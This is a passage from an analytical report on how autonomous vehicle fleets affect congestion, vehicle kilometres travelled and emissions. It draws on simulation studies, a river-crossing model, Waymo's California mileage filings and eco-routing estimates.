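Toso and colleagues also proved that on parallel roads, under mild conditions, a larger fleet never makes traffic less efficient. So on a crossing like this one, a small selfish fleet can do harm only if one road was already noticeably faster than the other with only human drivers. A transport office can measure this difference in travel time on its own corridors before any fleet arrives.

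A fleet is less certain to reduce travel costs across a whole city, because people travel between many different places. In *The Impact of Optimized Fleets in Transportation Networks*, Battifarano and Qian (2023) constructed an example in which a small selfish fleet raises total travel cost even though all the other drivers choose their routes perfectly. Larger fleets lower it. By their calculations, a selfish fleet would need to include 33% of vehicles to bring the Sioux Falls road network to the system optimum, and 83% in Pittsburgh. Fleets that large are a long way off, so the benefits at the bottom of the table above are too.

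### A third of the drivers in Csömör

On a real street map, the operator has no formula for choosing routes, so the cars have to learn which ones to take. *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) simulates 1,200 drivers in Csömör, a small town in Hungary. Each drives from one of two starting points to one of two destinations within an hour, choosing among three routes. After 1,000 days, 377 randomly chosen drivers switch to autonomous cars. These cars train for 3,000 days while the human drivers keep their habits, and then both groups learn together for another 2,000 days.

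Each car learns alone, using deep Q-learning (a neural network that estimates how good each route will be), and the cars share no plan. Strictly speaking, then, this is a test of many cars with the same objective rather than of a coordinated fleet. The objectives differ somewhat from those on the river crossing:

- Selfish cars minimise their own travel time.
- Competitive cars do the same but also try to lengthen human drivers' trips.
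- Collaborative cars give equal weight to their own time and the average for autonomous cars.
- Social cars give equal weight to their own time and everyone's average.
- Altruistic cars count only everyone's average, which is closer to what Jamróz and colleagues call social.
- Malicious cars only try to lengthen human drivers' trips.

The table shows how average travel time changed between the last 100 days before the conversion and the last 100 days of the experiment. Each figure is the mean of three runs, and a minus sign means travel time fell.

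| Objective | Autonomous cars | Human drivers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | −4.6% | +0.7% | −1.0% |
| Competitive | −4.6% | +0.8% | −0.9% |
| Collaborative | −4.3% | +0.7% | −0.9% |
| Social | −4.2% | +0.7% | −0.9% |
| Altruistic | +23.1% | −0.3% | +7.1% |
| Malicious | +36.3% | +5.4% | +15.1% |

Whenever the autonomous cars' routing gave some weight to the fleet's own travel time, those cars became up to 5% faster and human drivers became slightly slower. Total travel time fell, unlike in the first-day river calculation. If the two groups initially had similar trips, the autonomous cars saved about three times as much time as the human drivers lost. A city could in principle use some of that gain to compensate human drivers, which isn't possible when losses exceed gains.

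The routes take between 41 seconds and a little over three minutes on an empty road, so 4.6% is only a few seconds.

The altruistic cars tried to shorten everyone's trip but made total travel time 7% longer. This is probably because one car's choice barely changes the average travel time of the cars around it, so the car learns mostly from noise. The social cars, which put half the weight on their own travel time, avoided that problem but behaved much like the selfish ones.

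The malicious cars often took the longest of three routes because it has priority at a junction near the destination, and a stream of cars with priority can leave long queues on the other approaches. A two-road model can't represent this tactic. The malicious cars also did more damage after human drivers began adapting than before. Human adaptation reduces the harm on the river crossing, so the Csömör result is evidence that adaptation doesn't always protect people. But the cars were also still learning, which may explain some of the extra damage.

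The averages also hide differences between trips. With every objective, some human drivers had longer travel times, while others had shorter ones or no noticeable change, depending on where they started and where they were going.

### What closer following would change

So far the fleet's cars have taken up as much road as anyone else's. Connected cars that brake together could drive closer to one another, and Mehr and Horowitz (2019), in *How Will the Presence of Autonomous Vehicles Affect the Equilibrium State*, cite an estimate that road capacity could triple if every vehicle were autonomous and connected. With a mixture, they use this formula:

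capacity = 1 / (α/M + (1 − α)/m)

Here α is the autonomous share of cars on the road, m is the capacity with human drivers only, and M is the capacity with autonomous cars only. Each human-driven car uses 1/m of the road and each autonomous car uses 1/M, and the formula averages the two, weighted by their shares. Capacity rises faster as the autonomous share grows. If M is three times m, a 10% share adds 7% to capacity and a 50% share adds 50%.

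On the river crossing, if each of the 100 selfish cars needs only a third of the space, route A takes 12.6 minutes and the human drivers average 14.3, compared with the original 15.0. But the formula assumes that an autonomous car can follow any car closely. If the short gap works only behind another connected car and the cars arrive in random order, only about 2% of the gaps on route A would shrink, because the fleet makes up 15% of the traffic there. The human drivers would then average 15.2 minutes, which is slower than the original 15.0. An operator who promises extra capacity should have to state which of these assumptions applies.

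Extra capacity can also increase total delay, because drivers change their routes to use it. Mehr and Horowitz assume that every vehicle, autonomous or not, takes its own fastest route. They prove that total delay never rises if everyone travels between the same two points and autonomy improves every road in the same proportion, but that it can rise if either condition fails.

One of their examples has three places, X, Y and Z. Seventeen units of traffic go from X to Y, 90 go from Y to Z, and 20 go from X to Z, either directly or through Y. Then all the X-to-Y cars become autonomous and take up a quarter of the space they did before. Their numbers imply that, with times in minutes, the trip from X to Y drops from 18 to 9.5. This draws more X-to-Z traffic through Y, which crowds the road from Y to Z and lengthens the trip for the 90 units there from 91 minutes to 95.3. Total travel time rises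 by 1.4%, although every road can carry at least as many cars as before.

Another example shows Braess's paradox again. The connecting road in the middle of the network gains capacity, so more drivers use it and overload the roads on either side. Mehr and Horowitz report that total delay rises from 504.3 to 518.6, or 2.8%, when a tenth of the cars become autonomous. Those totals can be reproduced only if the connecting road can carry fifty times as many autonomous cars as human-driven ones. With the more realistic doubling of capacity printed in the article, the same calculation gives a rise from 544.8 to at most 547.0, or 0.4%.

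They also show that total delay cannot exceed 4/3 of what it was without autonomous cars if autonomy improves every road in the same proportion and delay rises linearly with traffic. That limit is a worst case over all possible networks, and at 33% above the original delay it is too loose to be much use for any particular city.

### Three objections

The effects are only a few per cent. Human drivers' travel times rose by 0.7% in Csömör when the autonomous cars were selfish, and by 1.7% in the Ingolstadt simulation by Psarou and colleagues. Jamróz and colleagues argue that their model, if anything, understates the problem, because a real city offers a fleet many more routes, traffic fluctuates in ways that software can exploit, and real people are more varied than simulated ones.

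That reply holds only if fleets find the opportunities. They may not, since learning algorithms rarely beat human drivers in the URB benchmark. Even when Akman and colleagues replaced every driver in Saint-Arnoult with a CAV, which removed the problem of unpredictable humans, no algorithm beat simply taking the route that is fastest on an empty road. Jamróz and colleagues concede that real operators won't know travel times as precisely as in their model.

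The size of the fleet matters more for the near future. If the fleet on the river crossing replaced only ten drivers, each remaining human driver would lose about two seconds, too little for anyone to notice or for a traffic count to detect. Together, the 990 human drivers would lose about 39 minutes, while the ten fleet cars would save about 15 minutes in total. Whether a city considers this a problem depends on whether it looks at the loss per driver or the total.

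The best of the three objections is that many people already follow navigation apps. If apps send people to the faster road, human drivers are closer to the user equilibrium than the river model assumes, and a small fleet has smaller differences in travel time to exploit. Jamróz and colleagues acknowledge that real drivers may have better information than their simulated ones.

But app users do the same thing as a small selfish fleet. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 drivers follow an app that always picks the faster road, while the other 700 choose by habit. All 300 end up on A and save almost nothing, and the other 700 average 15.9 minutes, 43 seconds longer than before. A coordinated selfish fleet of 300 leaves the same 700 about two seconds better off. At that size, the delay comes from hundreds of cars each taking the faster road, and coordination reduces it.

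Battifarano and Qian go further and argue that navigation apps may be fleets themselves. A company that predicts traffic while directing part of it has to account for the effect of its own directions, and one way is to minimise the average travel time of all its users. Some users would get slower routes, but most people make many different trips and would save time overall. Users would find it very hard to check whether a company was doing this. Battifarano and Qian point out that people already accept Google's fuel-saving routes, which the app labels as slower. They describe what companies could do and why they might want to, but don't measure what companies actually do. If they are right, the "human-only" baseline in a city may already contain one or more coordinated fleets.

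No operator is known to route against other drivers, and nothing in the evidence here suggests that any does. The malicious and disruptive fleets come from experiments in which researchers chose the fleet's objective.

A fleet can slow human drivers through ordinary selfishness. In the river calculation, the operator never considers the human drivers, yet they end up 25 seconds slower. Jamróz and colleagues make the same point about their simulations, where a modest fleet that only minimises its own total time harms others as a side effect. A small malicious fleet and a small selfish one choose the same road, so looking for evidence of bad intentions would miss this harm.

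The commercial incentive is harder to dismiss, because an operator gains customers when driving one's own car becomes unpleasant. Akman and colleagues list pressure on human drivers to join commercial routing schemes as a risk of the technology. In a later theoretical study, Jamróz and colleagues found that a fleet trying to maximise its market share may deliberately randomise its routes, which would make travel times erratic from day to day.

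## Counting extra distance from detours and empty vehicles

A city has to measure longer trips separately from slower ones. The usual measure of distance is vehicle kilometres travelled (VKT), the total distance that all vehicles drive, with or without passengers. American sources use vehicle miles travelled (VMT), where a mile is 1.61 km.

A fleet can raise VKT when its software sends occupied cars on longer routes to save time and when its cars drive empty. The evidence on detours comes from calculation and simulation, while the figures for empty driving come mostly from records that operators file with the state of California.

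### Detours on the river crossing

We assume route A is 4 km long and route B is 12 km, so each car that switches from A to B adds 8 km. Nothing else affects distance in this example, so VKT depends only on the number of cars on each road.

| Traffic pattern | Cars on A | Cars on B | VKT | Average time (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User equilibrium | 755 | 245 | 5,960 | 16.4 |
| System optimum | 597 | 403 | 7,220 | 14.8 |
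| Habitual drivers, no fleet | 650 | 350 | 6,800 | 15.0 |
| Habitual drivers and 100 selfish fleet cars | 685 | 315 | 6,520 | 15.3 |
| Habitual drivers and 100 social fleet cars | 597 | 403 | 7,220 | 14.8 |

Moving from the equilibrium to the optimum cuts travel time by 10% and raises vehicle kilometres travelled (VKT) by 21%, which is about 800 metres of extra driving for each minute saved.

The 100 selfish cars crowd onto the short road, so VKT falls by 4% and the human drivers' trips become 25 seconds longer. The 100 social cars shorten the human drivers' trips but raise VKT by 6%. Extra mileage and harm to human drivers can therefore come from different objectives. If a city judged operators by mileage alone, it would reward the selfish fleet despite the delays to human drivers, while judging by average travel time alone would reward the social fleet, which adds the most driving.

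This pattern depends on the shorter route also being the faster one. Suppose route A were instead an 8 km motorway and route B a 6 km trip through slow streets, but the travel times stayed the same. The selfish fleet would then add 70 km, about 1%, and also slow the human drivers.

These are all first-day figures. Once human drivers have adjusted according to the logit formula with β = 5, a selfish fleet with a 10% share lowers VKT by only 1.5% compared with traffic before it arrived. At a 50% share it raises VKT by 2.4%, and at 100% by 8.9%, because a large operator sends more of its cars over the long road. VKT returns to its old level at a fleet share of about 27%, which is also where human drivers stop losing time. The two must coincide in this model because, when route A carries as many cars as it did before the fleet, travel times on both roads and total distance are also the same as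 before.

### Detours on real streets

Most of the simulations described so far report travel time but not distance. For instance, Psarou and colleagues found that travel time for human drivers in Ingolstadt rose by 1.7%, but a fleet could cause that rise while driving either more or fewer miles than the people it replaced.

The URB benchmark is an exception. In the original article, which reports the best of three runs and not the average of five, Akman and colleagues found that the learning algorithms lengthened the average trip by 10 to 80 metres in Saint-Arnoult and Provins. Most of this extra distance seems to come from cars that hadn't learned which route was good. Cars that picked routes at random added about 100 metres in Saint-Arnoult and 60 in Provins, roughly as much as the worst of the learning algorithms. The one trained fleet that beat human drivers on travel time, in Saint-Arnoult,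 added only about 10 metres. Cars that always took the route that would be fastest without traffic added no distance.

Few simulators calculate a true system optimum, so it is unclear how much one would lengthen trips in a real city. The 21% increase on the river crossing is a poor guide because it assumes an alternative three times as long. If route B were 5 km long, the same shift of 158 cars would raise VKT by less than 4%. A transport office can roughly estimate the extra distance on its own corridors by multiplying the number of cars a routing scheme would move by the difference in length between the two roads.

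An operator can measure detours directly by dividing the distance of each occupied trip by the length of the shortest legal route between the same two points. On the river crossing, this ratio averages 1.49 at the equilibrium and 1.81 at the optimum. Outsiders can't calculate the ratio for real robotaxis in California. As Abdelhalim (2026) notes in *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles*, Waymo blacks out much of the public version of its reports to the state, though it leaves the monthly totals readable.

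A robotaxi company may also route a car differently depending on whether it is carrying a passenger. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Traffic Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Network with Capped Customer Waiting*, assume that a robotaxi takes the fastest route to a pickup, because a customer is waiting, but may take a slower one, up to a set limit, with a passenger aboard. They assume the reverse for human ride-hailing drivers, who may wander on the way to a pickup and then drive the passenger by the fastest route. Both are assumptions about behaviour, though they fit how each kind of service works.

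Rules about where robotaxis may drive can change distances too. On 17 November 2026 California ordered Waymo off the state's freeways after what the company called "recent freeway construction zone encounters" on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Trips that would have used a freeway must now use ordinary streets, which can be shorter or longer but will usually be slower. The state's distance figures for the last quarter of 2026 will include this change, so it would be a mistake to attribute any shift in them to routing software.

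### How a robotaxi's mileage divides up

Robotaxi operators that carry passengers in California must report to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) every quarter. The monthly totals divide a robotaxi's driving into three phases: waiting for a request or moving to a better place to wait, driving to a confirmed pickup, and carrying a passenger. Empty distance, which the industry calls deadheading, is the distance driven in the first two phases.

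The table shows what this meant for Waymo in California in two quarters of 2026. The figures for April to June come from monthly totals compiled by Platform Aeronaut, a website that imports the operators' filings. The figures for July to September are calculated from the quarterly figures in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

| Miles per completed ride | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
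|---|---|---|
| No ride assigned | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Driving to a pickup | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Passenger aboard | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Total | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| Empty share | 41.1% | 47.9% |

The empty share, the figure people usually quote, can be misleading because it falls when passengers take longer trips, even if the cars drive just as far empty as before. Miles per ride show how much driving each extra passenger trip adds, so an assessor should ask for both figures.

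Mileage totals also depend on which driving is counted. According to CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting*, the state's rules for pilot services cover distance driven "during passenger service". In July 2022 Waymo corrected three early pilot reports that had wrongly included test driving and cars that only its own employees could hail. A city measuring how much all driverless cars add to its traffic would have to count testing as well, which would give a higher figure.

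### Waymo's first three years in California

Abdelhalim added up Waymo's monthly totals from August 2023, when its full-time commercial service began in San Francisco, to December 2025. The cars drove 86.3 million miles on 13.8 million trips. Passengers were aboard for 53.6% of that distance, so the cars drove about 40 million miles empty.

The service became more efficient as it grew. In the first month, cars carried a passenger for only 36% of their miles. By the end of 2025, the average empty distance per trip had fallen from about 5.1 miles to 2.8. Drives to pickups became shorter, probably because a larger fleet and more riders spread the cars more evenly. The time between trips fell to about 18 minutes, compared with an average of 28.6 minutes over the whole period. The distance cars drove with no ride assigned fluctuated without a clear trend.

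But the passenger share stopped improving in mid-2025 and stayed between 55% and 57% for the rest of the year. Passengers travelled farther on each ride because Waymo had expanded into suburbs and begun using freeways. This was largely offset by a slight rise in empty miles per ride, from 2.7 in July to 2.9 in December, based on the monthly totals on Platform Aeronaut.

Abdelhalim's plateau did not last. The passenger share reached 59% in April and May 2026, and 41.1% of miles were empty over that whole quarter. From July to September, Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California, 18% more than in the previous quarter, but gave 3% fewer rides. The empty share rose to 47.9%, and about 85% of the additional distance had no passenger.

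Both quarterly figures hold up when checked, though not equally well. The monthly filings on Platform Aeronaut add up to exactly 41.1% for the second quarter, although the site marks its 2026 rows as partial sums because Waymo withheld some values. The 47.9% comes from the third-quarter filing as compiled by another website, Robotaxi Tracker. Hubbard's other figures agree with it, since 4.08 million rides averaging 4.25 miles come to 52% of 33.3 million miles, leaving about 48%. CPUC posts the filings themselves, so a regulator who plans to act on the number should recalculate it from them.

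Hubbard offers three possible reasons for the jump and says one can't tell from the filings which is right. The fleet may have grown faster than demand, which was weak in July and August. Waymo may have been moving cars into position for new territory. Or the cars may have been badly distributed as freeway driving resumed in late July after a pause of more than two months.

Drives to pickups became about a fifth longer per ride. If there were simply too many cars, these drives should have become shorter, because riders would have found a car closer by. The increase fits better with a fleet spread over a wider area, although cars that can use freeways again may also accept pickups farther away. The monthly breakdown could help separate the explanations. Rides jumped by about 24% a week in September, so if surplus cars were the main cause, the empty share should have fallen sharply that month.

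Empty driving can outweigh a saving from routing. On the river crossing, the 100 selfish cars cut VKT by 280 km by crowding onto the short road. If they were robotaxis that drove 4.4 km (2.7 miles) empty per ride, as Waymo reported for April to June 2026, they would add 440 km of empty driving. VKT would then rise by 2.4% instead of falling by 4%, and at Waymo's July-to-September rate it would rise by 5%. This assumes that every passenger used to drive the same trip alone. The increase would be larger if some of them used to take a bus or stay at home.

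### Is a human driver any better?

The comparison depends on what a robotaxi replaces. A private car seldom drives empty, so each ride that moves from a private car to a robotaxi adds the full empty distance. If 41.1% of a robotaxi's distance is driven empty, it adds about 0.7 km for every kilometre with a passenger. At 47.9%, it adds more than 0.9 km.

Waymo's share of empty driving differs little from that of Uber, Lyft or taxis. Abdelhalim cites a 2019 estimate by Henao and colleagues that human ride-hailing drivers drive more than 40% of their distance without a paying passenger. Waymo's share was close to that in the spring of 2026 and clearly above it in the summer. David Zipper, a contributing writer at Bloomberg, complained in Streetsblog California's *Driverless Taxis Spend as Much Time Without Passengers as Normal Taxis* (2026) that industry insiders had promised "very low levels"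 of empty driving.

In their study of charging and repositioning, Afèche and colleagues quote another common figure for late 2025, that Waymo's cars spent 44% of their driving time without passengers. This matches the share of miles the cars drove without passengers in the last quarter of that year, so the figure probably measures distance, not time. The difference matters because an empty car moving slowly through city streets takes up road space for longer than its mileage suggests.

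Arielle Fleisher, Waymo's policy development and research manager, wrote in *Waymo Speaks* (Streetsblog USA, 2026) that about 40% of ride-hailing miles are empty and that this generally holds for automated fleets too. She argues that Waymo has a stronger reason than Uber or Lyft to cut the figure, because it pays for every empty mile itself, while they leave that cost to their drivers.

Operators have some incentive to limit empty miles, which require labour as well as electricity and tyres. Hubbard reports that Waymo's staff had to help a car remotely 4.9 times per 1,000 miles in both quarters. But an empty mile is cheap without a paid driver, and sending a car towards likely customers may win a ride that a competitor would otherwise get. After three years, the operating record shows no clear advantage over human drivers.

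Fleisher also argues that cars drive less far to the next passenger where riders are close together, so she objects to a report by the campaign group Open Plans and researchers at Hunter College that applied Californian figures to New York. The Californian records partly support her, since empty miles per trip fell while ridership grew. The size of the service matters too. Zoox, which runs a much smaller robotaxi service in the state, drove about 57% of its miles empty in June 2026, judging by the three phases that Platform Aeronaut lists. The site's separate total for that month is lower than the three phases combined and would give 51%. A city should check whether demand is similar before using another city's percentage.

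### What happens if cars can't wait at the kerb

When a robotaxi has no ride, it can park or keep moving. *Staging at the Curb*, a 2026 study by researchers at Ajou University in South Korea, UC Irvine and UC Berkeley, tested how much that choice matters by simulating 1,700 cars serving 68,000 trips a day in San Francisco. Waymo provided about 51,000 rides a day in all of California in September 2026, so the simulation describes a future fleet.

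In the baseline, cars could wait at the kerb between rides. Autofleet, whose simulator the researchers used, reported that forbidding this raised the fleet's daily distance by nearly 60%, or more than 200,000 km. That is about 125 km per car per day, or more than eight hours of circling at 15 km/h.

People have reported the result in three ways that are easy to confuse. *The Robotaxi Curb Dilemma* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that the fleet drives 564,650 km a day under the ban and that allowing kerbside waiting cuts this total by nearly 60%. But a ban that adds 60% raises the total from about 353,000 km to 565,000 km, so lifting it cuts the total by about 37%. Fleisher writes that waiting at the kerb reduced empty miles by more than 60%, which is compatible with a 37% cut in the total because empty miles are only part of it. Together, these two cuts imply that the simulated cars drove at most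 about 40% of their distance empty when they could park and 62% when they couldn't.

The size of the increase depends on what the software does with cars that have nowhere to stop. Michael Hyland, one of the researchers, told Hubbard that the simulator sends such cars on short "fake" trips around places where it predicts demand. Fleisher says the model also moved empty cars into off-street car parks when demand was low. A real operator facing a ban would have a strong reason to rent more parking than that, so the 60% is better read as an estimate for a badly prepared ban than as a forecast. The model also leaves out congestion. Circling cars would slow other traffic, and Hyland expects the effect to be worst in parts of the city that are already crowded.

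Narrower rules add far less empty travel. When the researchers banned waiting only in residential areas and at metered spaces, empty travel rose by 5.4%, Autofleet reports. Based on the figures above, that is less than 8,000 km a day for the whole fleet.

Waymo had an interest in the study's result. Hyland says that the company approached the researchers, believing that kerb access would benefit both itself and cities, and that it helped to design the experiments, though the researchers made the final choices. Chris Kucera, a San Francisco transport advocate, says in a Streetsblog SF opinion article, *San Francisco Should Not Give Free Curb Space to Waymo* (2026), that Waymo also funded the study. Autofleet writes that the analysis used data provided by Waymo. Hyland, who as a co-author is the better authority, says that the company supplied only a rough idea of its fleet size, and that the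 parking data came from the firm INRIX and the trip data from another firm, Replica.

A ban would still add distance. Hyland admits that this was obvious beforehand and that only the amount was interesting. Kucera's stronger criticism concerns the comparison. San Francisco lets robotaxis wait at the kerb if they follow the ordinary parking rules and pay the ordinary fees, so the simulation's baseline is closer to what happens now than the ban is. The 60% is therefore distance that a new ban might add, not distance that new parking rights would save. Waymo says that it prefers off-street car parks and limits itself to one waiting car on each side of a block. Its 41% to 48% empty share comes from a fleet already allowed to park.

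### Fleet size, short waits and repositioning

The distance an operator's cars drive empty depends largely on how many cars it runs, how quickly it promises to reach a rider, and where it sends cars between rides.

*Relocating shared automated vehicles under parking constraints* simulates a fleet in Amsterdam that is large enough to serve passengers well at peak hours. At other times, a substantial share of the cars are idle and need rules about where to go. A smaller fleet would have fewer idle cars, but riders would wait longer and some would give up.

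Keeping waits short requires many idle cars. If idle cars are scattered at random, the average straight-line distance from a rider to the nearest one is 1/(2√d) kilometres, where d is the number of idle cars per square kilometre, so halving the distance takes four times as many cars. In a city of 120 km², about the size of San Francisco, the average pickup distance is 0.55 km with 100 idle cars and 0.27 km with 400.

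Whether the extra 300 cars add to traffic depends on what they do while they wait. At 68,000 trips a day, or about 2,800 an hour, the shorter pickups save roughly 780 km of driving an hour. That saving remains if the extra cars park, but if they circle at 15 km/h, they add 4,500 km an hour, almost six times what they save. A promise of fast pickups can therefore reduce empty distance or greatly increase it, so an assessor should ask for the parking arrangements along with the promised waiting time.

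The same formula helps explain why a growing service becomes more efficient. The number of idle cars needed for a given wait depends on the area served, not the number of riders. A hundred circling cars add 1,500 km an hour, which is 3 km per ride for a service with 500 rides an hour but about 0.5 km for one with 2,800. Expanding into thinly populated suburbs reduces this gain, because the operator needs many more idle cars to reach a few more riders.

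Operators have commercial reasons to accept some empty distance. Caragiannis and colleagues describe pickup time as arguably the most critical measure of success for a ride-hailing platform, because short waits keep customers and keep cars busy. In the model by Hou and colleagues, travellers who would wait too long drive themselves instead. An operator may therefore lose riders if it minimises empty distance, or put many empty cars on the streets if it minimises waiting. A regulator can't tell from mileage alone whether an operator has struck a reasonable balance, so the same table should include waiting times.

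Whether to reposition a car also depends on its battery. In the model by Afèche and colleagues, it may be worth sending a well-charged car from a quiet district to a busy one. A car with a low battery, if sent, would soon have to drive to the depot, possibly from farther away, so the manager may do better to charge it first. Two cars in the same spot can therefore get opposite instructions, and a rule banning empty trips between districts could increase driving elsewhere.

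Depot locations matter for the same reason. A car with a 400 km range that drives 5 km to a depot and 5 km back uses 2.5% of its range on the trip. If it recharges after using half its battery, or if the depot is twice as far away, the trip takes 5% of the distance it can drive between charges. Placing depots near the areas with the most riders is one of the few ways to cut empty distance without making anybody wait longer, although land there is expensive.

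Operators can also reduce mileage by carrying more people per trip. Waymo's cars averaged about 1.4 passengers per trip throughout Abdelhalim's study, which indicates that strangers rarely shared rides. Two riders on similar routes need two pickups whether or not they share, but if they share, one car can cover most of the distance instead of two. Abdelhalim cites earlier research on Chicago suggesting that operators need to both offer shared rides and expand their service area to reduce empty miles. So far, Waymo has expanded its service area with very little sharing.

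## Converting distance and congestion into emissions

Driving extra kilometres burns more fuel and spending less time in traffic saves some, so a city needs both figures to estimate how a fleet affects emissions. Most of the evidence on how the two effects compare comes from simulation and calculation, but researchers have also run two large experiments on real roads, one on a highway in Tennessee and one in ten American cities.

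The shortest or fastest route doesn't always produce the least emissions. Maglaras, Boustras and colleagues (2026), in *Routing Around the Queue*, simulated petrol cars on two roads between the same points. The direct road is 2,230 metres long, has two sets of traffic lights and takes 161 seconds at the speed limit. The bypass has no lights, but it is 6% longer and has a lower speed limit, so it takes 211 seconds. In light traffic, a car emitted 475 grams of carbon dioxide (CO2) on the direct road and 433 on the bypass. When about twice as many cars arrived as the first set of lights could let through, trips on the direct road took 339 seconds on average and the bypass's emissions advantage grew from 8.9% to 20.5%.

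### Distance against time

The simplest useful model has two terms:

emissions = a × distance + b × time

Here a is what a car emits per kilometre and b is what it emits per hour on the road, so b/a is the number of kilometres of driving that emit as much as one hour on the road. On the river crossing, moving from the user equilibrium to the system optimum adds 1,263 km and saves 26.4 vehicle-hours. Emissions therefore fall only if an hour on the road emits more than about 48 km of driving.

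To estimate a and b, an assessor needs a car's consumption at several average speeds. *The Penetration Rate Effect of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Houshmand, Wollenstein-Betech and Cassandras, 2019) lists figures that earlier researchers simulated for three standard American test cycles, with average speeds of about 78, 32 and 11 km/h. At these speeds, a petrol car gets 52.8, 32.1 and 16.4 miles per gallon, and an electric car gets 5.2, 4.8 and 3.1 miles per kilowatt-hour (kWh). Fitting the formula to these points gives the values below, which reproduce every figure to within about 5%. The petrol values assume 8.9 kg of CO2 per US gallon. The electric values are in kWh because the CO2 per kWh depends on the power grid and scales a and b equally.

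| | Petrol car | Electric car |
|---|---|---|
| a, per kilometre | 69 g CO2 | 0.10 kWh |
| b, per hour | 3,075 g CO2 | 1.13 kWh |
| Driving equal to one hour in traffic | 45 km | 11 km |
| Effect of 1,263 extra km | +87 kg | +127 kWh |
| Effect of 26.4 hours saved | −81 kg | −30 kWh |
| Net change at the optimum | +6 kg (+0.5%) | +97 kWh (+11%) |

For petrol cars, emissions are about the same at the optimum and the equilibrium. The estimated value of an hour ranges from 38 to 61 km depending on which two of the three test cycles are used, and the break-even point lies within that range. Houshmand and colleagues also give a more detailed formula for an Audi A8, in which fuel per mile depends on average speed. On the same two roads, it gives 2.7% lower fuel use at the optimum than at the equilibrium. In a city full of petrol cars, emissions should therefore change by a few per cent in either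 direction, and a 10% saving in time does not imply a 10% saving in emissions.

An electric car uses almost no energy while standing still and recovers some in braking, so congestion wastes less energy than it does in a combustion car. The extra distance therefore uses about four times as much energy as the shorter travel time saves.

The same numbers give a rule of thumb for any detour. It lowers a petrol car's emissions if each extra kilometre saves at least 80 seconds of driving, but an electric car needs to save more than five minutes per extra kilometre, which few detours do.

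### What speed, stops and hills add

The two-term formula would have ranked the roads incorrectly in the bypass simulation. The bypass was longer, and it was also slower unless the lights on the direct road delayed cars by about 50 seconds, but cars emitted less on the bypass because they didn't have to stop.

MOVES, the emissions model of the US Environmental Protection Agency, accounts for stops by calculating the power a car needs in each second. According to Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues (2026), in *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing*, the calculation comes to:

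power = A·v + B·v² + C·v³ + M·v × (acceleration + 9.8 × slope)

Here v is the speed in metres per second, M is the mass in tonnes, and A, B and C are constants that describe rolling and air resistance for each type of vehicle. MOVES then divides by a standard mass and looks up an emission rate. With the constants for an ordinary passenger car, cruising at 50 km/h on a level road takes 3.9 kilowatts (kW). At that speed, a 1% slope adds 2 kW, and accelerating gently, by 1 metre per second every second, adds more than 20 kW. Because the car has to speed up again, a stop at a red light adds much more to emissions than the wait itself.

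Air resistance grows with the square of speed, and at 110 km/h the car needs 2.4 times as much energy per kilometre as at 50 km/h. Petrol engines are inefficient at low power, so fuel use per kilometre is also high in crawling traffic and is lowest at some steady middle speed. *A Review on Energy, Environmental, and Sustainability Implications* (Taiebat, Brown and colleagues, 2018) cites an estimate that going from 70 to 80 miles per hour raises energy use per mile by 13.9%. A fleet that diverts cars to a motorway may therefore save time but use more fuel.

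The fuel saved going downhill doesn't fully offset the extra fuel used going uphill, either. In the Audi formula, each 1% of uphill slope adds about 15% to fuel use. A 3% climb uses 51% more fuel than a flat road and the same slope downhill uses 34% less, so the round trip uses about 9% more.

To find out how much fuel goes on stopping and starting, Ji and colleagues used roadside camera measurements of speed to reconstruct more than 500,000 trips along four miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville. They replaced each trip with the smoothest one that started and finished at the same moments, never overtook the original car and never fell more than 0.1 mile behind it. The smooth trips emitted 9.8% to 14.1% less CO2, depending on the lane, and about 30% less nitrogen oxides (NOx). Both trips in each pair covered the same distance in the same time, so the formula a × distance + b × time would give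 the same emissions for both.

Heavy vehicles lose more energy in each stop, so a route that suits a taxi fleet may be a poor choice for a delivery fleet. Smoothing stop-and-go driving cut CO2 emissions by about 26% for articulated trucks and 32% for smaller trucks.

### Choosing routes for low emissions

Eco-routing means choosing the route with the lowest predicted fuel or energy use. Google says that Google Maps considers the average consumption of vehicles in the region, hills, stop-and-go traffic and the type of road, and that it recommends the most efficient route when that route takes about as long as the fastest one. When Google launched the option in Europe, it gave an example of a trip that takes nine minutes longer and saves nearly 30% of the fuel. Typical savings are smaller. Taiebat and colleagues cite about 5% for one Chevrolet model, and *A survey on the impacts of recommender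 systems* (2024) mentions a comparison that also found a saving of about 5%.

These savings add up to large totals. Google put the saving at 1.2 million tonnes of CO2 between October 2021 and December 2022, as reported in Carz's *New Google Maps feature shows most fuel efficient routes* (2023). In Brazil, Google estimates that 45 million users saved 2.1 million litres of fuel in September 2025, which is less than 50 millilitres each. Google calculated the first figure by comparing the fuel for the routes people drove with the fuel for the fastest routes. This comparison covers only the driver's own car and leaves out how the route change affects everyone else.

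On the river crossing, that omission matters a great deal. The table below applies the two-term formula to four traffic patterns.

| Traffic pattern | Cars on A | Average time (min) | All petrol (kg CO2) | All electric (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User equilibrium | 755 | 16.4 | 1,253 | 905 |
| System optimum | 597 | 14.8 | 1,259 | 1,002 |
| Each driver takes the cleanest route for their own car | 1,000 | 25.0 | 1,558 | 871 |
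| Lowest total for petrol | 682 | 15.3 | 1,235 | 943 |

Route A is so much shorter that it stays the cleaner choice for any single driver, however long the queue. If every petrol driver minimises their own emissions, all 1,000 take A, spend 25 minutes on the trip and emit 24% more than at the equilibrium. An operator minimising total emissions would send 682 cars over A and cut emissions by 1.4%. With electric cars, minimising total energy use would put about 940 cars on A. Energy use would fall by 4% and the average trip would take 22 minutes, so switching an all-electric city to pure eco-routing would cause heavy congestion for a small saving in electricity.

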